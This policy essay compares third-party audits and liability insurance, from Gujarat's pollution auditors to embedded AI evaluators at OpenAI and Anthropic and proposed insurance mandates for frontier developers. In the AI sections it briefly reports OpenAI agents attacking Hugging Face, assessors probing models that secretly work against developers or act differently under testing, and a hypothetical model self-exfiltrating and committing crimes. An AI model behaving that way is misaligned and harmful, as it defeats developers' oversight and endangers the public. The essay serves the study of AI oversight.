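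A second experiment alongside the first tested the more obvious remedy of extra government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the project, describes hiring retired officials to double inspections from about two to four a year per plant. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty. The analysis was preliminary, and the estimated effects of audits and inspections are too close to prove that audits work better. The result does suggest that finding more violations may achieve little unless violators then face consequences.

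### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot show which part of the package improved reporting, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Random assignment may have had the largest effect, since a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor who reported a violation. The backchecks or the higher fees may have mattered more, as higher fees gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a group of plants for each workable combination of the parts. That would have meant about a dozen groups of 40 plants, and 40 is probably too few to detect an effect of this size. Reporting improved further when accuracy pay began in the second year, but other things may have changed that year too.

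The formula above gives some reason to keep the backchecks. Random assignment reduces *s* to zero, so an auditor no longer loses business by reporting truthfully. But the auditor can still save money by inventing readings, or earn money from bribes or side contracts like those Chinese cities gave their monitoring companies.

It is also unclear how long the benefits lasted. Plants had not returned to their earlier pollution levels by the final survey, about six months after the last audit visit. Gujarat's regulator reportedly moved to random assignment in 2015, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since, and auditors and plants have had years to find ways around the new rules. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

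### Licensed private verifiers for AI

Several proposals would create a market for auditing AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls it "regulatory markets". In her version, developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, favours a similar system that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. The private bodies are usually called independent verification organisations.

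Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. The state would therefore set the outcomes it wants, and verifiers would compete to find good ways to check for them.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a more cautious version that spring. Its law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but not fully protect it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

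A full shield from lawsuits gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. The shield is worth most to the developer with the most to fear from lawsuits, so the riskiest company would pay the most for a lenient auditor. Connecticut's rule provides only a partial shield, because a court can still examine whether a certified company was careful.

An AI Frontiers essay objects that under all these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier. It favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk has a financial stake in judging it correctly.

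This objection is stronger for AI than for factories because an AI verifier would have fewer clients. An audit team in Gujarat could have 15 plants, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A verifier with two such clients is in the position of the two-client auditor above, for whom honesty is profitable only if the regulator catches at least 30% of false reports. The regulator may struggle to catch that many, since the scheme is premised on verifiers knowing more about AI than the regulator does.

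Gujarat's regulator could withdraw auditors' licences for inaccurate reports, but the threat did little until someone began repeating the measurements. Letting the state withdraw a bad verifier's licence may therefore not be enough. Hadfield's proposal holds private regulators to outcomes, which is better than judging their paperwork. But the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that may never happen or may happen only once, so a verifier could be lenient for ten years and still have a perfect record.

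A better reply is that a system of licensed verifiers doesn't require developers to choose their own. Connecticut could approve five verifiers, collect a fee from each company that wants a certificate, and assign the verifier by lot. Companies could no longer shop around, but verifiers could still compete to win state approval and to develop better tests. This would answer most of the objection. It might also reduce demand, because Connecticut's certificates are optional and a developer that can't pick its verifier may decide to go without a certificate. A compulsory scheme would avoid that problem.

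### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

Developers have begun letting outside assessors into their offices under private contracts. Until recently, most outsiders tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, a safety group that began as a nonprofit, the behaviour arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

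On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors. Their tasks differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The public, in two reports, after redaction |
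| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | The public, after redaction and for released models only; a board committee gets everything |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' inner workings to help monitor and debug training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |

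The first three are doing something like an audit. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

OpenAI sets the limits of what assessors may see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months with "scoped rules of access". METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one unreleased, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They also see selected tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further request. Transluce says that this is not employee-like access, and it will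 publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Access to people is even narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee would have to disclose anything awkward with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that embedded assessment has no established standards yet.

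Even when a conversation with an employee has been approved, Apollo cannot publish what the employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some such rule is reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But this rule leaves OpenAI to confirm the evidence against itself. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

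OpenAI may also ask for redactions. For Apollo these can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not remove something simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Apollo argued for embedded assessment on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in those models. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee oversees the company from within, so giving it the findings is no substitute for letting someone outside read them.

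These terms are still better than the old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's earlier contracts. Assessors had to submit their work for written approval before publishing, and anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. The contract terms were confidential too, whereas the new assessors can at least describe the restrictions they worked under.

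OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that a criminal could use. Researchers who find software flaws commonly give the company 90 days to fix them, then publish even if the company hasn't finished. Without such a deadline, a company could delay publication of an embarrassing finding until it no longer mattered.

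The early signs are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo accused OpenAI in early December of narrowing the project. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the project as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to answer the question it set out to study. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

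### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did and has so far gone further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

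METR's earlier review, of a pilot risk report in 2025, relied on internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. An assessor in that position depends on the company to hand over the right documents. One with an employee's access might find documents that staff didn't think to mention or preferred not to mention.

A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the contract terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.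 Anthropic decides what falls into each category, so it partly controls how narrow the categories are.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon showed how much redaction can matter. It studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had described in October. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

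That may well be true, and it is a respectable safety reason, but an outsider can't tell it apart from a wish to hide something. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a missing piece of evidence is unfavourable. If the company would redact 90% of unfavourable evidence and 60% of favourable evidence, a redaction should raise their estimate only to 27%. If strict categories let the company redact only 10% of favourable evidence, the same redaction should raise their estimate to 69%. Narrow categories therefore release more information and also make the remaining gaps more suspicious, and so more damaging to the company.

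In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and Anthropic had not accepted that they had. An assessor afraid of losing its access could easily have left out this disagreement.

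### How both arrangements compare with Gujarat

| | Gujarat reform | OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, by lot | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Central pool, at a flat rate | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | METR relies on donations |
| Who repeats the measurements | Independent agency, for a random 20% | Nobody, under the announced terms | Nobody, under the announced terms |
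| Who can remove findings | Nobody, before the regulator sees them | OpenAI, for confidential information | Anthropic, within set categories |

The AI arrangements do best on payment, because the auditors don't rely on fees that a developer could cut off. METR says its funding comes from donations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot.

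The developer can still cut off access, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models needs access about as much as an audit firm needs fees. Transluce and OpenAI intend to agree a larger assessment for early 2027 but have not settled the details. Even without a threat, an assessor can notice that OpenAI will receive its current report before those details are settled. In the formula, the possible loss is now a future invitation instead of a client, and *s* is still above zero.

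METR has disagreed with Anthropic, and Apollo has publicly complained about OpenAI, which is evidence that this pressure has not silenced either group. But neither has yet had to publish a finding that would stop a company from releasing a model worth billions of dollars. The pressure will be greatest then, and an assessor that the company cannot drop will be most valuable.

Neither arrangement has anything like the backchecks. OpenAI's four assessors have separate tasks, so comparing their reports would not show whether one of them had made a mistake, even if all four were honest. A second group could repeat a random fifth of the first group's tests. This would be harder than taking a second reading at a chimney, because the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and the software around it, and the second group would need the same access as the first.

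The largest difference is in the consequences of a bad report. Gujarat's plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to read the reports and punish the worst offenders. An unfavourable report on OpenAI or Anthropic would embarrass the company and might alarm its customers or board, but it wouldn't by itself trigger a penalty or delay a release. Gujarat's extra inspections suggest that finding problems may not be enough, since they turned up more violations without clearly reducing pollution.

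A scheme closer to Gujarat's would collect a levy from every frontier developer and let an independent office assign the assessors. A developer could reject an assessor as a security risk, but would have to give the office a reason. The office would get the full report, and only the public version would be redacted. This requires no new science, but developers would have to give up choices that both companies have so far kept. They are unlikely to do so unless a law makes their rivals do it too.

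### Too few assessors, with too many ties

Random assignment needs enough qualified assessors to draw from, and AI has few. Gujarat's auditors had to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, which many people have. An assessor of frontier AI has to understand how models are trained, how they may behave differently when tested, and how a company's internal monitoring works. Most people who know these things work for the developers or could earn more by joining them. When OpenAI released a downloadable model in 2025, it ran experiments to find out how dangerous someone could make the model by retraining it. It asked outsiders to review the experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the large developers had the equipment and expertise to repeat them.

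As a result, the same groups assess several companies. METR is assessing OpenAI and Anthropic, and has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company supplied its most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts could appear. Working with several companies makes METR less dependent on any one of them, as with the ten-client auditor. But it also means that a blind spot at METR would affect the whole industry, and that few groups could backcheck its work.

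Money is becoming less of a constraint, at least for the best-known group, METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If each assessor costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for about 140 assessors for one year. Training people and agreeing on methods take longer than raising money. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that testing a complete AI agent remains expensive.

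Donations can also raise questions about an auditor's independence. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Some commentators have therefore questioned METR's independence from Anthropic, though the connection is indirect and does not show that anyone influenced a finding. METR says it will disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. The field is so small that a rule excluding everyone with a friend, spouse or former colleague at a developer might leave nobody to do the audits.

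Commercial ties are easier to regulate. Anthropic says an evaluator should neither hold equity in the company it evaluates nor depend on it financially. Accenture, a consulting firm that is another of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture is far too big to depend on one partner, but it still has that partnership to lose. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. The offer also shows how much money a developer can put forward apart from fees for an assessor's reports. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can limit such offers.

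A levy would replace the donors and developers as the source of money, but whoever ran the pool would hold the power that the donors and developers hold now. Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to keep them independent.

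## Can liability and insurance make the operator bear the risk it creates?

An unfavourable audit has little effect on a developer unless somebody acts on it, and people the developer has harmed have a reason to act. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A court has to decide who caused the harm and how large it was, but it doesn't have to decide which precautions the firm should have taken. That choice stays with the firm, which knows its plant best and saves money whenever a precaution costs less than the harm it prevents.

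The main alternative is negligence, under which a firm pays only if it was careless. Courts mostly judge this by comparing the firm with the rest of its industry, although in theory they compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. So if every firm skips a precaution, a victim will struggle to show that any of them was negligent.

Both rules depend on victims proving their case. If victims succeed half the time, the firm expects to pay for only half the harm, unless courts raise the damages to make up the difference.

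### When the firm cannot pay

Strict liability also fails if the firm doesn't have the money. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell set out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a plant that has a 2% chance each year of an accident costing other people $10 billion. After an accident the firm loses its $1 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $9 billion. The firm can add three precautions, one after another:

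| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of accident | Average saving to the firm | Average saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better alarms | $3 million | Falls from 2% to 1% | $10 million | $100 million |
| Containment wall | $20 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $5 million | $50 million |
| Duplicate plant controls | $80 million | Falls from 0.5% to 0.2% | $3 million | $30 million |

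The firm buys the alarms but not the wall, because the wall costs four times what it would save the firm. The wall is well worth building once the victims' losses are counted. But the firm would make the same choice if the accident did only $1 billion of damage, and raising the damages to $20 billion would not change it, because the firm has only $1 billion to lose.

One effect works in the other direction. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that if the accident happens anyway, the money the firm spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. But when the chance of an accident is 1%, this discounts the precaution by only about 1%.

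A government can require the firm to insure against the full $10 billion. An insurer that charges the expected loss would charge $100 million a year if the firm had only the alarms, and $50 million if it also had the wall. The wall costs $20 million and now saves the firm $50 million in premiums, so the firm builds it. The firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because $90 million of the $100 million premium protects the victims rather than its own assets.

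This works only if the insurer can tell whether the wall exists. If it can't, and charges the same premium either way, the firm gains nothing by building the wall. The firm also has no reason to keep the alarms working, since the insurer now pays the $1 billion the firm would have lost. Because of this moral hazard, badly designed insurance can leave a firm less careful than it was when it was uninsured and couldn't pay for all the damage.

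### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Over 15 million people in the United States live less than a mile from an oil or gas well, according to UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. Many of the wells belong to firms that run only one or a few. A neglected well can contaminate groundwater. A firm whose wells are nearly empty can sell the last of the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug the wells.

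In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond or equivalent insurance to cover clean-up if the operator could not. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore measure the law's effects by comparing the output of firms that had already posted bonds with that of similar firms that had not yet done so.

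The law left insurers to judge which drillers were safe. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based premiums on whether a driller could afford clean-up and on its safety record. A firm with little money and a bad record therefore faced the highest premiums.

Many small firms left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left each year. The years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year of the phase-in.

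| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records instead of stopping. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the phase-in year, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. Many of these transfers came in the two months before a firm had to post its bond. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Renewing a licence had no clear effect on output in other years, so renewal doesn't explain the cut. The lost production was mainly expensive oil that may have done more harm than it was worth.

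After the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about three unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter per lease, with most of the improvement among small firms. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The evidence on blowouts is the weakest of the three. Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms, so it is unclear whether they fell most among the firms for which the bonds mattered most. The estimated fall shrinks to 51% when he uses neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, which still suggests a substantial effect. He also measures the drop in blowouts and violations from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to comply. Firms may have improved their practices early to get a better price from insurers, but another change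 at the same time could also have caused the drop.

The bonds were also small. An operator with 99 wells had to post $50,000, or about $500 a well, far less than it costs to plug one. So the rule did not make firms bear the whole cost of their wells. Much of its effect probably came from requiring each firm to find an insurer or bank willing to vouch for it.

A firm can also pass its liability to a poorer one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue firms. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Texas still had thousands of unused wells in 2025, some leaking brine or methane, when its legislature passed another bill to make companies pay for more of the clean-up (Texas Public Radio, 2025).

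### Private insurance against state funds

Underground fuel tanks in the US allow a comparison between insurance that charges more for riskier tanks and insurance that doesn't. Most of these tanks are at petrol stations, and the older steel ones corrode and leak into groundwater. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Station owners protested that private insurance was expensive or unavailable, so many states set up public funds that charged every owner the same small fee, typically $100 a tank per year, regardless of the tank's age or construction. Fuel taxes supplied the rest of the funds' money.

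By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 Michigan owners had to buy private insurance. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared leaks in the two states and in Indiana, which also kept its fund.

Private insurers charged more to cover riskier tanks. One large insurer's yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one, but over 30 years it saved more than $5,300 in premiums, in today's money. An owner replacing a tank therefore had a reason to buy the safer kind even if no inspector ordered it.

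The table shows the yearly number of reported leaks per 100 sites:

| State | Cover after 1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules made owners replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

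That may be an overestimate, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 per 100 sites. On that basis, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks and saved about $245 million, which is still a good result for a change in who sells the insurance.

About the same share of sites closed in all three states, so Michigan did not improve simply by losing more petrol stations. Station owners there seem to have replaced or closed the worst tanks sooner. In Illinois, where the state fund charged owners nothing extra for waiting, many sites stayed open until the federal deadline and then closed all at once.

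Private insurance could also have encouraged owners in Michigan to hide leaks, but they had little to gain from doing so. The same large insurer raised premiums by 10–20% after a leak, so an owner paying $1,500 a year would pay up to $300 more a year. Failing to report a suspected leak carried a federal penalty of $11,000 a day, and a hidden leak would probably be discovered when the owner removed the tank or tried to sell the site.

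Fines alone might have achieved less. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that small firms can escape a fine after an accident by going bankrupt. A firm has to pay its insurance premium every year, while it still has money.

### How nuclear owners pay for each other's accidents

An accident at a nuclear plant could cost more than any single owner or insurer can pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor owners must cover harm to the public in two layers. The owner of each site first buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress decides how to handle any remaining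 costs. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

Suppose a nuclear accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and every reactor owner then owes $100 million for each of its reactors, even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. An owner in Arizona therefore has a financial reason to care how a plant in Pennsylvania trains its staff.

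But the owner whose plant has the accident owes the victims no more per reactor than any other owner does. The shared payment therefore gives owners a reason to watch each other but only a weak reason to be careful themselves. To encourage that care, the arrangement relies more on each owner's fear of losing a plant worth billions.

Even so, an owner may not pay to watch the others. Suppose an inspection programme would cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. It would save the owners $9.5 million a year on average, but only $100,000 per reactor. No owner would pay $5 million alone for that, but if all of them shared the cost, each would pay about $53,000 per reactor and come out ahead.

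The US nuclear industry created an inspection programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how it operates. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant owners fund, inspects and grades plants with the help of engineers on loan from other companies. It relies largely on embarrassment among plant managers. The owners also have a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL requires its customers to join INPO and uses the inspection results to set premiums, so owners pay more for a plant with a bad report.

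If embarrassment fails, INPO can turn to the federal regulator. In one case it gave the regulator damaging information about a plant's owner, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. Trout argues that the regulator's power to revoke licences, and the threat of tighter rules, help keep the private system working.

Shared interests can also lead owners to protect each other from scrutiny. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal embarrassing details about both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Because plant owners share a reputation, they benefit from keeping the industry's problems quiet as well as from preventing accidents. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish its plant reports.

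American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because the federal regulator tightened its rules over the same period and there is no group of similar plants without INPO for comparison. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither the peer inspections nor the government's had caught the damage.

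The absence of meltdowns is also weaker evidence than it seems. US reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since the accident. Even if each reactor had a 1 in 1,500 chance of a meltdown each year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record is therefore too short to show whether the annual risk per reactor is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

The shared payment also does little to explain why owners set up INPO. Congress introduced the payment in 1975, but owners acted only after an accident had turned the public and the regulator against them. The payment was only $5 million per reactor at the time, and owners have never had to make one. Fear for the industry's reputation was probably the stronger motive.

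### A narrow mandate for frontier developers

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the operator was already taking too little care and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research.

On the first condition, he expects insurance to help least with ordinary product accidents. A chatbot that gives bad advice loses customers, so its developer already has a reason to fix it. That incentive is weakest for rare disasters that hurt people who are not customers, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory during testing and committing serious crimes.

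On the second condition, insurers make the most effort when they have a few large clients, because close inspection then costs little compared with the possible loss. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Mutuals and specialist insurers tend to do best. Strict liability also helps, because under negligence an insurer can often save money by helping a client look careful rather than be careful.

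Trout had argued that the main problem with AI developers was that they could not pay for a disaster. To test this, he asked which of them could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could, but many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might raise the money from investors, though a disaster might also scare those investors away.

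Trout's figures are from 2025, and the companies have grown quickly. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and expected $13 billion in 2025, but he cites a report that the company's own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. A company in that position would need money from investors to pay a $20 billion judgment.

The $20 billion test also reflects what insurers can pay, which may be far less than an AI disaster would cost. An engineered pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, more than even Alphabet could pay. Trout's finding therefore applies to disasters about as large as the worst industrial accidents, and has little bearing on the worst ones that AI experts fear.

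He concludes that other problems matter more at this scale. Developers are racing each other, their founders tend to be overconfident, and rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. One company's disaster could also turn the public against all of them. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That isn't evidence, but in the earlier race models, firms may also cut corners on safety even when they bear the whole cost of their own accidents.

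Trout proposes that governments require insurance under narrow conditions:

- The requirement would cover only the few developers at the frontier, and only specified catastrophic risks.
- Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for things like biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.
- A developer could not use a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures only its parent.

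Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the limit. He expects nobody to sell cover much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like the nuclear industry's, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

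Insurance coverage alone would do little to make a rich developer careful. It would cover the first $2 billion of damages, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would otherwise have to pay itself. For such a company, the whole safety benefit depends on the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices.

A mutual of five AI developers would give its members a much stronger reason to watch one another than the nuclear mutual does with 95 reactors, because each would bear a fifth of a shared loss. But the electric utilities that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies, so they could show each other their plants without losing customers, while AI developers would be opening their laboratories to direct rivals. The developers might also agree on lenient standards, and competition law could limit what they share.

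### The case against relying on insurers

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much less hopeful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argue, among other things, that competition discourages insurers from making their clients safer. If an insurer spends $1 million improving a client's safety, a rival that spent nothing can offer that client a lower premium the following year. Insurers may also charge too little to win business, or encourage clients to fill in checklists that do not reduce harm.

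Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply lessons from cyber insurance to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure a particular company is, so they rely heavily on simpler facts such as its size and industry. If an AI insurer did the same, a developer that doubled its safety testing would still pay the same premium. Cyber threats also change quickly, so past claims are a poor guide to future losses.

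Their most serious objection is that after an attack, insurers often bring in lawyers who manage the response and try to keep damaging findings out of court. This can reduce what the client and its insurer have to pay, but it also makes it harder for anyone to learn from the attack. Insurers want smaller claims, and they can get them this way without preventing harm.

Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a client that lacks basic protections, as cyber insurers do with companies that let staff log in with only a password. He also argues that crude pricing is better than none, because a premium that rises with the scale of a developer's business will discourage it from expanding too fast, even if it doesn't reward careful testing. He notes that cyber insurers have stayed profitable through several major attacks. In 2017, when two attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses,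 claims came to 32.4% of premiums. That shows insurers charged enough overall, but they can do that without making any client safer.

The wider evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. According to the studies Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes leads to more of it, while insurance against large spills and tank leaks tends to reduce them. One American study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Another found that insurers covering company directors do little to prevent misconduct.

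These results may differ because insurance works best when the insurer can easily check what makes a client dangerous. A fuel tank's age and walls are easy to inspect, and insurers have records of thousands of leaks. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI, and the model may change several times during a policy. In this respect, insuring an AI developer seems closer to cyber insurance than to insuring a petrol station.

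The essay in AI Frontiers argues for insurers over auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer has its own capital at stake. But a developer free to choose its insurer can look for a lenient one, and the insurer may take years to find out that it charged too little. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening within ten years, and by then the person who sold the policy may have collected several bonuses and left.

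### What AI policies cover

Much of the insurance cover that AI developers had at the start of 2026 came from ordinary business policies that did not mention AI. A technology company's professional liability policy may pay if its software gives a customer bad results. General liability insurance may pay if an AI system in a physical product injures someone. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so insurers may be covering more AI risk than they intended.

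Insurers have begun to change their policy wording. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers see a new market. Trout lists specialist products from Armilla, Testudo, AiShelter and his own employer, as well as offers from the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. These cover small and medium-sized failures of AI products.

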